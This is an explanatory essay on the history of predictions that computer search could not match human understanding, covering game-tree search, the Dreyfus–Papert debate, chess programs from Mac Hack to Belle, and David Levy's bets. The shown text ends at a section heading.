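# The track record of predictions that search and computing power could not replace human understanding

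## What does it mean to say that search cannot replace understanding?

In artificial intelligence, search means working through the possible solutions to a problem, or the possible moves in a game, until one is good enough. Computers do this much faster than people. Since the 1960s, philosophers, scientists and expert players have argued that chess, Go, mathematics, language and other tasks also require something that faster search could never supply, which they called insight, intuition, judgement or understanding. Some, like the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, even sorted tasks by whether a computer could do them. Several of these predictions failed publicly, most famously when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Others held for decades, and a few still hold. Researchers who promised quick success for machines also have a poor record.

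Whether a prediction failed depends on what it ruled out. A match can disprove "a computer will never play good chess" without disproving "a computer will never play good chess by brute force", and it may not settle whether "a computer will never understand chess" is true. Telling these predictions apart takes some knowledge of how a machine searches, which is easiest to learn from chess.

### How a program searches a game

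In a chess position with White to move, each legal move leads to a new position, each of Black's replies leads to another, and so on. These positions form a game tree, and its branching factor is the average number of legal moves in each position. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950), which most early chess programs drew on, puts the branching factor of chess at about 30. *Computer Chess and Search* (Marsland, 1991) puts it at about 35.

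In principle, a computer could choose the best first move in chess by following every line, or possible sequence of moves, to the end of the game and working backwards. Shannon estimated that one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, so a game of 40 moves has 10¹²⁰ lines. He wrote that a machine checking one line every millionth of a second would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. (The division actually gives about 10¹⁰⁶ years.) This exponential growth in the number of possibilities is called the combinatorial explosion, and nearly every argument that search must fail starts from it.

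A chess program has to stop searching before the game ends and estimate who is winning. It does this with an evaluation function, a formula that scores a position without looking further ahead. Shannon's sample formula gives 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. The king counts for 200, so that losing it outweighs everything else. The formula takes off half a point for each badly placed pawn, adds a tenth of a point for each legal move, and then subtracts the other side's score, counted the same way. Shannon offered these numbers as rough estimates and warned that the formula makes sense only in quiet positions. Halfway through an exchange of queens, it would show one side a queen ahead even though the other is about to recapture.

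The program then uses a rule called minimax to choose a move from the scores at the end of each line. Suppose White can play A, B or C, and Black has three replies to each, which makes nine final positions to score. White wants a high score and Black a low one, so the value of each White move is the lowest of the three scores that can follow it. In Shannon's worked example these values are +1 for A, −7 for B and −6 for C, so White plays A. B might turn out better if Black blundered, but minimax values each move on the assumption that Black will not. For deeper trees, the program works back from the final positions to the current one, taking the lowest value where Black chooses and the highest where White chooses.

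Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same answer as plain minimax with less work. Suppose the program has scored all three replies to A and found that A is worth +1. It turns to B, and the first reply scores −7. B can now be worth at most −7, whatever the other two replies score, so the program drops B without checking them. If the first reply to C scores −6, it can drop C too, and it has scored five positions where plain minimax scores nine. (Alpha and beta are the two running bounds, the scores each side is already guaranteed.) The saving depends on luck or good judgement about what to try first. If the program had started with B, then C, then A, each move would have improved on the one before, and it would have had to score all nine positions.

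Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore worked out the best case in 1975. With W moves at every position and an even depth of D, the smallest possible number of final positions, in the formula that Marsland reproduces, is

W^(D/2) + W^(D/2) − 1

which gives 5 for the little tree above. For a search six moves deep, three by each side, the numbers look like this:

| Search, six moves deep | Final positions to score |
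|---|---|
| All 30 moves at every position | 30⁶ = 729,000,000 |
| Only 7 moves at every position | 7⁶ = 117,649 |
| All 30 moves, alpha-beta at its best | 53,999 |
| Only 7 moves, alpha-beta at its best | 685 |

Shannon rounded the top row up to a billion positions and estimated that, at a millionth of a second per position, a move would take more than 16 minutes. At the same speed, 53,999 positions would take about a twentieth of a second.

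The seven-move rows have a precedent in Alex Bernstein's 1958 program, which ran on an IBM 704. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, it considered the seven most plausible moves in each position and looked four moves ahead, two by each side. That is 7⁴, or 2,401 final positions, and it took around eight minutes. But choosing seven moves out of thirty can exclude a strong move, while alpha-beta skips only lines that cannot change the result. Shannon pointed out that a move that looks bad at first sight, such as one that leaves a piece open to capture, is frequently very strong, and a program that screens moves by their looks will never find it.

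Real programs get quite close to alpha-beta's best case. Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994), in *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, measured tournament programs for chess, checkers and Othello. Except at the very end of the search, when a line could be dropped, the first move the program tried was enough to drop it more than 90% of the time. But the number of positions still grows exponentially with depth. At its best, alpha-beta roughly doubles the depth a program can search with the same amount of work, and at twelve moves deep it must still examine about 1.46 billion positions.

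### Search, knowledge, learning and scale

Brute-force search tries many possibilities with little knowledge to choose among them. Heuristic search uses rules of thumb to skip the ones that look poor, as Bernstein's program did. The distinction isn't sharp, because chess programmers call a program brute-force if it examines every move to a fixed depth, even though it still relies on a person's judgment that a queen is worth nine pawns. Such built-in human knowledge can be in the evaluation function, the rules for skipping moves or a stored book of openings. A programmer can include a lot of it or very little, however much the program searches.

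Newell and Simon (1976), in their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture*, gave a good example of what people think search lacks. Two diagonally opposite corners are cut off a chequerboard, leaving 62 squares, and the problem is whether 31 tiles, each the size of two adjacent squares, can cover the rest. A machine could try every arrangement and find that none works. But one can also notice that the missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Since every tile covers one square of each colour, the tiles cannot cover the board. This observation replaces the entire search, and for Newell and Simon this was the point of intelligence, because a problem-solver who knows enough hardly searches at all. They added that whoever finds the colour argument may also have been searching, but among ways of describing the problem instead of ways of laying tiles.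 If they were right, insight and search are not rivals, and the claim that one cannot replace the other needs restating.

Learning from data is a separate method. The programmer has the machine adjust a model's internal numbers until its outputs fit many examples or the results of its own games, instead of writing the knowledge in by hand. Shannon considered a program that would tune its evaluation formula this way, but thought the methods available in 1950 were impractical. Once such methods became practical, a trained model, or learned guide, could replace the rule of thumb and the hand-written formula. It could be used to decide which options a search tries first or to estimate how good a position is.

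A system that learns uses computing power at two stages. Training computation builds the model, once, before anyone uses it. Run-time computation answers one question or chooses one move. A chess program with a hand-written formula uses practically all its computation at run time. A language model, which is trained on text to predict what comes next, may take months to train on thousands of processors and then produce a short answer in a second. It can also use more computation at run time by writing out longer reasoning, or by producing many answers and using a verifier, a procedure that checks whether an answer is right, to pick one that works.

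"Search will not do it" and "scale will not do it" are different claims. Scale means more computation, usually along with larger models and more data. Search is a procedure that can use very little computation, as when a robot mouse tries each turning in a maze. A very large model that answers straight away has scale but does no search, in this sense, when it answers. So someone who said in 1990 that no search program would ever translate well could be right, even though someone who said that no amount of computation would ever produce good translation was wrong.

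People confuse search with learning partly because both are alternatives to building in what human experts know. Sutton (2019), a leading machine learning researcher, contrasts them with that approach in his short essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He names search and learning as the two main ways to use large amounts of computation, and argues that computation-heavy methods win in the long run. A learned guide may still hold a great deal of knowledge about its subject, even though no person wrote that knowledge down for it, so "brute force beats understanding" is a hasty reading of his thesis. Whether such knowledge counts as understanding is a further question.

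### Three kinds of claim and five verdicts

Here are three invented remarks about bridge, the card game.

Someone who predicts that "no computer will ever win a world championship at bridge" is making a performance claim, which is a claim that machines will not reach a stated level by any means. A single championship win by a computer would refute it.

"No computer will win one by dealing out the hidden cards in millions of ways and counting tricks." This is a method claim. It is the more cautious of the two because a champion program that used another method would not disprove it.

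"A computer that wins the championship still won't understand what a bluff is" is a claim about understanding. It already allows for the computer winning, so a win can't be evidence against it.

The method claim and the performance claim are easy to confuse. If machines can only search, then a claim about the limits of search as a method is also a claim about how well machines can perform. For much of the period, many people on both sides assumed something like this, and their arguments often failed because machines could do more than search. After a machine wins, people also shift from the performance claim to the method claim, from "it will never win" to "it won, but without understanding". Shannon anticipated this in 1950. He wrote that people generally hold that skilful chess requires thinking, so a machine that played it well would force them either to accept mechanized thinking or "to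 further restrict our concept of 'thinking'". Restricting the concept need not be dishonest, because some people had meant the narrower claim all along. To find out who had, one has to read what they wrote before the machine won.

Five verdicts cover what became of the predictions:

- *Failed by search.* A machine reached the level, and trying out possibilities did most of the work.
- *Failed by another method.* A machine reached the level mainly by other means, in most cases by learning from data.
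- *Held for decades, then failed.* The prediction was correct for twenty years or more before a machine reached the level.
- *Still standing.* No machine has reached the level or, for a method claim, none has done so by the method in question.
- *Too vague to test.* The claim names no task, level or test that could settle it.

Some predictions fit two of these verdicts. A prediction made in 1965 and disproved by a search program in 1997 both held for decades and failed by search, and reporting only the failure would be unfair to whoever made it. When a system uses a learned guide to steer its search, "failed by search" is misleading on its own, and we also need to check how well each part does alone. "Still standing" counts for much more when people have spent fifty years trying to overturn a claim than when the claim was made last spring.

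### What would count as understanding

Claims about understanding are hard to settle because there is no agreed test for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) calls it a "protean concept", and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says the field "remains deeply divided" on whether language models have any. Three working definitions are the most common in practice, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same machine.

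In one sense, understanding a task means doing it the way competent people do. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot had chess masters think aloud over a position. In one session that Shannon reports, the master examined sixteen lines and a total of 44 positions. A program that scores hundreds of millions of positions works differently, so by this standard it does not understand chess, however often it wins. Shannon would not have considered this a flaw, since he advised against designing the program "in our own image".

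Another definition of understanding is having a compact model that transfers to new cases. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) compares two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One stores a table of past observations and gets 83% of the test questions right. The other computes the distance from Newton's formula, ignoring air resistance, and gets 76%. The table has the deeper understanding if understanding consists in the test score, but if the score is only evidence of something inside the system, the formula has the better case, because it captures how distance depends on time. Only the formula can give an answer for a time that is missing from the table. This definition is the most useful of the three for judging a record of predictions, because one can check whether a system meets it by changing the problem. Old chess programs also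 fit it better than one might expect, since Shannon's formula is compact and applies to positions that nobody has ever seen.

The remaining definition requires the conscious experience of seeing how things fit together. Chen and colleagues note that philosophers disagree about whether understanding needs this experience. Match results and exam scores don't directly show whether it is present, so a claim that relies on this definition is too vague to test unless the person making it says what outward difference the missing experience would make.

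With present systems, we need to interpret even tests of transfer carefully. When a person explains a disease well, we expect them to diagnose it well too, and we are mostly right. Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* that this inference is unreliable for language models. Studies of the models' inner workings show that many parallel mechanisms contribute to each answer, some sound and others crude shortcuts, so a model may explain a disease correctly and then diagnose it badly, or the reverse. A model could score 95% on a medical benchmark while relying heavily on the shortcuts. Anyone who claims that a model does or doesn't understand therefore needs to specify what the claim is about and which new cases it covers.

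## Why did informed people expect search to fail?

Herbert Simon started the dispute with a banquet speech in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. Simon, who had written some of the first artificial intelligence programs with Allen Newell, told the Operations Research Society of America that there were now machines that think, learn and create. He then made four predictions for the next ten years. A digital computer would become world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or statements about them. Simon and Newell published the speech as their joint work in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958).

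Newell and Simon had some grounds for optimism. Their Logic Theorist program had proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a founding work of modern logic, and a program at the Los Alamos laboratory had beaten a beginner at chess on a six-by-six board. But the chess program they wrote with their colleague J. C. Shaw played poorly, and in October 1960 it lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. The Chessprogramming wiki quotes a chess expert who had read about that program and laughed at Simon's prediction, "because I knew too much about chess". Deep Blue's victory came thirty years after the prediction's ten-year deadline.

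### Dreyfus's case against the digital computer

The best-known answer to Simon came from Hubert Dreyfus, who taught philosophy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, reviewed work on games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. Dreyfus found that nearly all of it had quick success on simple tasks, then unexpected difficulty, then hardly any progress. He compared the researchers to alchemists, who distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and, after that early success, spent centuries failing to make gold.

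The pattern was real, and *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (Chauvet, 2018) finds that it has returned about every thirty years since. But a stall may only mean that one method has reached its limit, so Dreyfus looked for a lasting cause. He thought people process information in three ways that a digital computer cannot, and that this lets them avoid the combinatorial explosion a computer has to deal with.

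Dreyfus used the term "fringe consciousness" for what we take into account without attending to it. His main example was a chess player whom Newell and Simon had recorded thinking aloud. The player notices that an opposing rook is undefended, and only then works through moves, such as pushing a pawn so that, if the bishop retreats, the player can give check with the queen and win the rook. Dreyfus called this second step "counting out" and agreed that machines can do it. Simon thought the player had found the rook through a fast unconscious search. Dreyfus objected that if the unconscious search were quick and accurate, the player would have no reason to switch to slow conscious counting halfway, and if it were inadequate, doing the same thing consciously would not help. He concluded that the player "zeroes in" by a different process, in which cues from all over the board make one area look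 promising.

He may well have been right about the player, but the dilemma is weaker than it looks. A fast, rough computation could pick out where to look, and a slow, exact one could check. A search with a learned guide works this way.

Dreyfus also thought that computers could not tell the essential from the accidental. To model how people plan a proof, Newell, Shaw and Simon divided twelve rules of logic into eight that change a formula a lot and four that only rearrange it. Their program could then solve a simplified problem with the eight alone and use the answer as a plan. Dreyfus pointed out that people had made this division before the programming began, so the insight was theirs. He argued that a second program written to make the division would also need a way to tell what matters, and so on without end. He rejected learning as a solution because he thought that nobody can learn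 from experience without already knowing what is essential in it. That premise was doubtful even then. Arthur Samuel's checkers program was already using its own games and master games to adjust its evaluation function, though Samuel had chosen what the function measured.

The remaining ability was tolerance of ambiguity. "Stand near me" means something different to a child in a crowd than to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos, and the listener interprets it only as precisely as the situation requires. Dreyfus believed that a computer must determine every meaning exactly. He drew on the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had argued that fully automatic, high-quality translation was unattainable.

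Dreyfus admitted that nothing up to that point suggested computers could not process the same information in their own way. He therefore turned to the information itself, arguing that the relevant facts in everyday life are endless. A bet on a horse could depend on whether the jockey has just had a fight with the owner, and no program could check every fact of that sort. The relevant facts in chess are limited, and he accepted that calculating the whole game is impossible only in practice. His only argument of principle about chess concerned the word "danger".

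Suppose a programmer wants a chess program to judge positions partly by which pieces are in danger. Whether a piece is in danger depends not only on whether an enemy piece attacks it, but also on what defends it, whether the capture would uncover a check or allow a forced mate, and who is ahead and who is attacking. As the definition becomes more precise, it eventually needs terms, such as the possibility of a forced mate, whose own definitions depend on which pieces are in danger. A programmer who cuts the definition short will get a program that plays crudely, and one who follows it through will get a program that loops forever without moving. Dreyfus thought human players avoid this because they define danger only as precisely as the decision in front of them requires.

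### A forecast for several fields at once

Dreyfus then made a table that sorted intelligent activities into four areas, with a forecast for each. These early predictions cover several fields and name tasks, so readers can check them.

| Area | Some of Dreyfus's examples | Suitable programs | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Associationistic | Memory games, mazes by trial and error, word-by-word translation | Decision tree, list search | Programmable |
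| II. Non-formal | Riddles, translating a natural language, recognising varied and distorted patterns | None | Intractable |
| III. Simple formal | Nim, checkers, proofs in decidable mathematics, reading a typed page | Algorithm, or search with limited growth | Programmable |
| IV. Complex formal | Chess, Go, proofs in undecidable mathematics, complex patterns in noise | Search that prunes by heuristics | Programmable only to a small extent |

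(A branch of mathematics is undecidable if no mechanical procedure can settle every statement in it.)

Dreyfus put chess in Area IV, separate from nim, a game of taking objects from heaps, although the rules of both games are equally exact. He separated them because a computer can calculate nim to the end but in practice cannot do this for chess. He allowed that the difference "need not be absolute", but held that it becomes a difference in kind once exponential growth sets in. This boundary depends on what computers can do in practice, so it may move as they get faster, and Dreyfus did not estimate how far.

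People have often misreported what Dreyfus predicted about chess. His critics liked to quote his sentence "no chess program can play even amateur chess", but it was a reasonable description of the programs of 1965. Newell and Simon (1964), in *An Example of Human Chess Play in Light of Chess Playing Programs*, thought that the best program so far was one from MIT, and they praised it for sometimes doing well against quite good players who gave it a handicap, such as playing without a queen. According to *MacHack Attack*, an article on Chess.com, Dreyfus asserted that no program could defeat even a ten-year-old, but he had in fact reported that one program had lost to one ten-year-old.

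But Dreyfus did make forecasts about what digital computers could do. He wrote that significant developments in Areas II and IV "must await computers of an entirely different sort", of which the human brain was the only existing prototype. He took the brain to be a physical device and thought that people might build something analogous, so he did not rule out intelligent machines altogether. Restricting the forecast to digital computers protects it less than one might expect, because the programs that later mastered chess, Go and translation, including the neural networks that some of his defenders count in his favour, all ran on digital computers.

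He was vague about timing. He wrote that "the boundary may be near", but also that only experiment could determine how far faster machines and cleverer heuristics would push it back.

Dreyfus noted in a footnote that wherever anyone had made the comparison, in checkers, logic, pattern recognition and chess, programs without heuristics had equalled or beaten programs with them. Hao Wang's theorem prover, which used no heuristics, had proved all 52 of the Logic Theorist's test theorems in under five minutes. Dreyfus used this evidence against Simon, who believed that heuristics were the core of human problem solving. It also gives some reason to think that computers do best when they exploit their speed instead of imitating people, in which case faster computers should do better still. Dreyfus drew that conclusion only for the simple tasks of Area III.

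### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on artificial intelligence at MIT, wrote a long and scornful reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He accused Dreyfus of a simple error of logic, which was to conclude that no algorithm could do a job because one had failed or because Dreyfus could not think of one. For instance, Dreyfus had argued that computers would take too long to search enormous lists of facts. Papert replied that this is like supposing one must read the whole telephone directory to find a number. Alphabetical order already makes that unnecessary, and programmers had more ingenious methods.

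Dreyfus had also described a circle in language: each word gets its meaning from the context, and the context gets its meaning from the words, so a computer would have to settle every word before it could settle any. Papert answered with two equations:

x + y = 101
x − y = 99

One cannot work out x without y, or y without x, but the two equations together give x = 100 and y = 1.

He answered the charge that the definition of "danger" is circular by pointing to recursive definitions, which programmers use all the time. The factorial of n is n times the factorial of n − 1, and the factorial of 0 is 1. This definition refers to itself but still produces an answer, because each step uses a smaller number and the steps stop at 0. Danger has no such obvious stopping point, so the example doesn't quite settle the matter. But a program can create one by looking ahead a fixed number of moves, and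 then it hardly needs a definition of danger. If a knight is in danger, some line of play a few moves long loses the knight, and Shannon's formula scores the resulting position three points lower. Dreyfus's remaining point is that stopping the definition early makes for crude play. How crude depends partly on how far ahead the program can look, which depends on the computer's speed.

Papert complained that Dreyfus never asked whether tasks beyond the computers of the day might be possible for a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity. Dreyfus's theory, he wrote, allowed no number between "twenty" and "enormous". The "twenty" came from Dreyfus's claim that checkers programs succeeded because one can explore all possibilities "to a depth of as many as twenty moves". Papert pointed out that even with five moves in each position, this would mean 5²⁰ lines, or about 95 trillion,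 which would take three years at a millionth of a second each. So the difference between checkers and chess was one of degree, since a search n moves deep has roughly 7ⁿ lines in checkers and 30ⁿ in chess.

Papert's calculation leaves out alpha-beta pruning, which at its best would reduce those 95 trillion final positions to about 20 million. A computer could examine that many in twenty seconds at the same speed. His point about algorithms applies to his own argument too, because a calculation that search is hopeless covers only the kinds of search that someone has thought of.

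He argued that introspection is no guide to what machines can do. Being human does not feel the way we imagine being a computer would feel, but we can learn little from that difference even about the brain. When we look at a clear blue sky, for example, we see no trace of the mosaic of separate cells in the retina. An engineer also cannot learn from how thinking feels whether a machine could get the same result by other means. This is a sound objection to Dreyfus's forecast, but it does not answer his criticism of Newell and Simon as psychologists, since they claimed that their programs explained how people think.

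Papert also pointed out that Dreyfus held machines to a standard that people don't meet, since people sometimes overlook winning moves. Dreyfus had argued that a program that skips some moves will sometimes skip the winning one, and inferred from this that people would always be able to win some games that machines could not.

Papert attributed most of the disappointing results to a lack of money and capable people, though he accepted that some things are impossible for any finite machine and that others needed better theory. The early chess programs had played so few games that he was almost sure they were full of bugs, which was plausible, though he could not prove it. He had shown that Dreyfus's arguments did not prove the tasks impossible, but he had not shown that anyone could do them. He also granted that ambiguity was a serious problem for programs that had to handle speech or text.

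### The game against Mac Hack

In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play chess against Mac Hack VI, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT. Dreyfus lost in 37 moves, according to the game list *Mac Hack VI (Computer)*. A newsletter for artificial intelligence researchers reprinted the game with Dreyfus's phrase about amateur chess as the only comment. Dreyfus protested that his phrase had been a statement of fact, not a prediction. Papert wondered whether Dreyfus would say the same about his claim that digital computers cannot behave intelligently if one behaved intelligently the next day.

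The game is modest evidence, since Dreyfus called himself a rank amateur, as *The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ" (1967) annotated* (2017) notes. Chess for All Ages (2017) reprints a report on one of Mac Hack's first tournaments, in January 1967, where it drew one game, lost four and received a provisional rating of 1239. The Computer History Museum's *Greenblatt, Richard oral history* (2005) gives a rating of 1400, the level of a good high-school player, while American masters are rated 2200 and above. So Dreyfus's description of chess programs was out of date within two years, but a program of that strength did not necessarily refute a forecast that chess would yield "only to a small extent".

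Mac Hack won by using rules of thumb to pick out plausible moves, not by brute force, though Greenblatt could set it to consider every legal move for the first few levels of the search. Heuristic search had done better than Dreyfus's footnote would suggest.

Papert argued that Mac Hack posed a dilemma for Dreyfus. If the program counted as a significant development, the reasoning that placed the boundary nearby had already failed. If it did not, a "near" boundary might lie beyond the ability of most human players, and researchers who hoped only for ordinary human competence were not deluding themselves.

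### The combinatorial explosion

Britain's Science Research Council, which funded most of the country's university science, commissioned an outside opinion from James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician known for his work on fluids. Lighthill's *Artificial Intelligence* (1972) surveyed the whole field, and the Council published it in 1973. Lighthill described it as the view of a lay person who had spent two months reading and talking to researchers.

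Lighthill based much of his case on the combinatorial explosion. Researchers had hoped to give a theorem prover some axioms about the world and have it solve difficult problems. But there are too many ways of combining the axioms for an unguided program to search. Lighthill was also disappointed that programs succeeded only when people had put in detailed knowledge of the subject, and that chess programs had reached only "experienced amateur" level.

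John McCarthy of Stanford University, one of the founders of the field, replied to the report in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*. He wrote that researchers had known about the explosion from the beginning, and that "heuristic" usually meant a device for reducing it. He admitted that some of them had briefly expected too much from general-purpose heuristics.

Lighthill's mathematics was correct, but a chess program only has to look further ahead or judge positions better than its opponent, who can't follow every line to the end either. With 30 moves in each position and alpha-beta at its best, looking one move deeper takes about five and a half times as much work. A computer a million times faster could therefore look about eight moves deeper, four by each side. That is a small gain for so much more computing power, but it might be enough to turn an amateur into a champion. We can't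 tell from the formula for exponential growth, because it doesn't include how playing strength depends on depth.

### How masters choose a move

The best evidence that chess needs more than search came from psychology. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot had chess players think aloud and found no sign that any of them considered more than a hundred positions in an analysis of up to fifteen minutes. Players may not mention every position they consider, but Newell and Simon thought the true number could be at most double. The chess programs they knew of examined between 50 and 800,000 positions.

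De Groot also tried to find out what separates strong players from weak ones. The number of positions they examined did not, and nor did his other measures of their search. A test of perception did. He showed players a position for three to seven seconds and asked them to reproduce it. Grandmasters did so perfectly, and weaker players did noticeably worse. (Even the weakest of them played in local tournaments, so the comparison does not include beginners.)

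In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon repeated this test and added boards with randomly placed pieces. On those boards the master's advantage almost disappeared. The advantage therefore came from recognising familiar groups of pieces, not simply from having a better memory. Chase and Simon proposed that these patterns bring good moves to mind. Their proposal fits Dreyfus's account of zeroing in fairly well, although Simon explained the skill by stored patterns, which a computer can also have.

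It was natural to conclude that a program should also rely on a lot of chess knowledge and little search. Newell and Simon describe a program for finding forced mates that had already given this idea some support. It found a combination eight moves deep after examining only 52 branches. Its main rule was to try first the moves that left the opponent the fewest replies.

McCarthy expected the same of chess in general, although he had spent years defending the field against its critics and had bet £250 that programs would get beyond the amateur level by 1978. He made a method claim, writing that master-level play would take more than improving the existing methods of searching trees. A program would have to recognise the patterns that correspond to "chess ideas", and probably also break a position down into separate problems.

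The studies of masters do not support this expectation, however. They show how people play well when they can examine only about a hundred positions in a quarter of an hour and so have to rely on recognising patterns. They do not show how well a player would do who knew much less but could examine a hundred million. Newell and Simon had been more careful in 1964, when they wrote that programs which search tens of thousands of positions almost certainly proceed quite differently from people. They were warning psychologists who wanted to use such programs as models of human thought, and a difference in method does not show which would play better.

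## How did computers come to beat the best chess players?

Shannon described two designs for a chess program in 1950, and most programmers of the next two decades chose the one he recommended. The other, type A, examines every legal move to a fixed depth and then scores the resulting positions. Shannon expected it to be "both slow and a weak player". It would see only three moves ahead for each side and would stop there even if a king was in check.

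Shannon's type B program differs in two ways. It follows forceful lines until the position is quiet before scoring it, for at least two moves by each side and at most about ten. It also rates each move by how much it deserves attention, with checks, captures and attacks near the top. The required rating rises as the search goes deeper, so the program follows fewer side lines. This is closer to how people play. Because the number of possible lines grows so quickly with depth, Shannon thought that "a little selection goes a long way". According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Type B Strategy*, most early programs were of this type, including Bernstein's.

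### Looking at every move

A program called Chess changed programmers' minds. Students at Northwestern University in Illinois began writing it in 1968, and it won the first three American computer chess championships, from 1970 to 1972, as a type B program. In each position a crude formula picked out the moves that looked best, and the search ignored the rest. Its main programmers, David Slate and Larry Atkin, still put its play at low class C, a modest club level, and expected "a series of ridiculous, humiliating blunders", in a passage reproduced in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Chess (Program)*. In 1973 they rewrote it to examine every legal move, which they called "ostensibly a more primitive algorithm".

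The more primitive algorithm, full-width search, looks at every move, so it can't omit a good one within its depth. A selective program risks doing so at every step. Suppose, for illustration, that its rules keep the best move 95% of the time. In a line six moves deep, they will keep all six best moves only about 74% of the time, and a single omitted reply can turn a winning line into a losing one. Cray Blitz, a later champion program that ran on a supercomputer, also began as a selective program but abandoned that approach. Marsland writes that the time saved was often not worth the risk.

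Full-width search also took less computation than Shannon had feared. He was writing before anyone had described alpha-beta pruning. That method requires trying good moves first, so Chess searched one move deep, then two, then three, and started each search with the move that had done best in the one before. Each extra move of depth takes about six times as much work, so the shallower searches together add only about a fifth to the total. The program also kept a table of positions it had already scored, because different orders of moves often lead to the same position.

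Slate and Atkin kept one half of Shannon's type B design. When their program reached its fixed depth, it continued to examine captures until the position was quiet. Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues explain in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (1990) that a program without this step chooses exchanges that look profitable only because its search stops before the opponent recaptures. It may also throw away pawns and pieces for no visible reason, a fault that programmers call the horizon effect.

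The new program lost to a rival called Chaos at the first computer world championship in 1974, so the case for full-width search was not immediately obvious. The results against people were more persuasive. According to Frey, in *CHESS 4.5*, few knowledgeable people in early 1976 would have bet that a program could hold its own against a player with an American rating above 2000. (Ratings are calculated from results. A player who is 200 points stronger than an opponent should score about three points out of four.)

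| Date | Opponents | Result for the program |
|---|---|---|
| July 1976 | Five players rated 1693 to 1784, in a California tournament | Won all five games |
| February 1977 | Minnesota Open, including players rated over 2000 | Won the tournament |
| April 1977 | David Levy, an International Master | Lost |
| September 1977 | Michael Stean, a grandmaster, at five-minute chess | Won |
| May 1978 | Walter Browne, the US champion, playing 44 opponents at once | Won |

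The wins against Stean and Browne make the program look stronger than it was, because people in fast games and simultaneous exhibitions tend to make short-term oversights that a full-width search can exploit. The two tournaments are better evidence. Slate and Atkin entered the California tournament with the same version that had played in 1975, but ran it on a more powerful computer. They were more surprised than anyone when it won every game.

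### Levy's bet

Levy had a financial interest in these results. In August 1968, when he was Scottish champion, he beat John McCarthy in a friendly game at a party in Edinburgh. McCarthy replied that a program would beat Levy within ten years, and Levy bet him £500 that it would not. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), Levy recalls that he was then earning £895 a year and thought McCarthy did not realise how difficult chess is.

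Accounts of the bet's terms differ, perhaps because nobody wrote them down. According to the Computer History Museum's caption for *International Master David Levy ponders next move against CHESS 4.6*, McCarthy bet the whole £500 himself. Levy and Newborn (1982), in *The Levy Bet*, report that McCarthy split it with Donald Michie, who was hosting him and Levy and ran the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh. In the oral history, Levy adds that Seymour Papert and the programmer Ed Kozdrowicki later joined for £250 each and that Michie doubled his share, which brought the total to £1,250. Papert had first offered to bet on five years instead of ten.

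The deciding match took place in Toronto in August 1978 against Chess 4.7 (4.6 in the museum's caption). Levy had noticed that programs were dangerous for about seven moves but could not calculate further ahead. He therefore checked for short-term tricks and otherwise made moves that seemed pointless but would matter much later. He overdid it in the first game and nearly lost, but managed a draw, then won the next two. In the fourth he tried a sharp, unsound opening to see what would happen, and lost. He returned to his slow strategy in the fifth game and won it, taking the match 3½–1½.

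McCarthy sent his cheque with a friendly letter saying that he did not mind losing, because he had expected Levy to lose to an intelligent program, and that he was sorry all the real progress had come from brute force. Kozdrowicki never paid. Levy won a second bet by beating Cray Blitz in 1984. But in December 1989, after 21 years in which his confidence had been justified, he lost all four games to Deep Thought, a machine built by graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University. He had predicted that score. "The program could just see too much," he said.

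### What an extra move was worth

Shannon had imagined a computer with a "chess organ" in place of its arithmetic unit, but thought it would be too expensive. Ken Thompson and Joe Condon of Bell Laboratories built one in the 1970s and called it Belle. In December 1978 it beat Chess 4.7, examining about 5,000 positions a second compared with its opponent's 3,600. Later versions examined about 160,000 a second. Belle became the first program with a US master's rating, at 2203, in September 1983, according to Creative Computing (1984). It reached that level without recognising "chess ideas", which McCarthy had thought programs would need to do to play at master level.

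Thompson also had versions of Belle that searched to different depths play one another, to measure how much looking further ahead improved a program's play. The ratings of 1970s programs rose almost linearly with search depth, and Hsu and colleagues put the gain at about 200 points for each extra move.

If searching one move deeper takes six times the work and adds 200 rating points, then doubling a computer's speed adds about 77 points. The world champion in 1983 had an international rating of about 2700, which Levy's rule of thumb converts to 2850 on the American scale, so Belle was about 650 points behind. Closing that gap would take a machine about 340 times as fast, or eight and a half doublings. At one doubling every two years, a program would catch the champion around 2000. In 1986 Levy made a simpler forecast of 1994 by extending the trend in programs' ratings from 1967 to 1985. The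 actual year was 1997, between the two forecasts.

Yet a panel of experts at a 1984 computing conference could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. Doubt was reasonable, because the straight line came from programs much weaker than a champion, and nobody knew whether it would continue. Extra depth might help little against a grandmaster who planned far beyond it, as Levy had.

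A 1979 game between two programs, Duchess and Chaos, shows how bad the problem could be. Duchess was well ahead in the endgame and had a plan that Frey considered simple: advance a pawn, march the king over to capture Black's last two pawns, and promote whatever was left. But the win lay much deeper than any program could search, so Duchess moved its pieces back and forth for hours until officials stopped the game after 110 moves. In 1991 Tony Marsland, whose survey is quoted above, wrote that researchers still thought this position was beyond brute force.

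### Forecasts about the world champion

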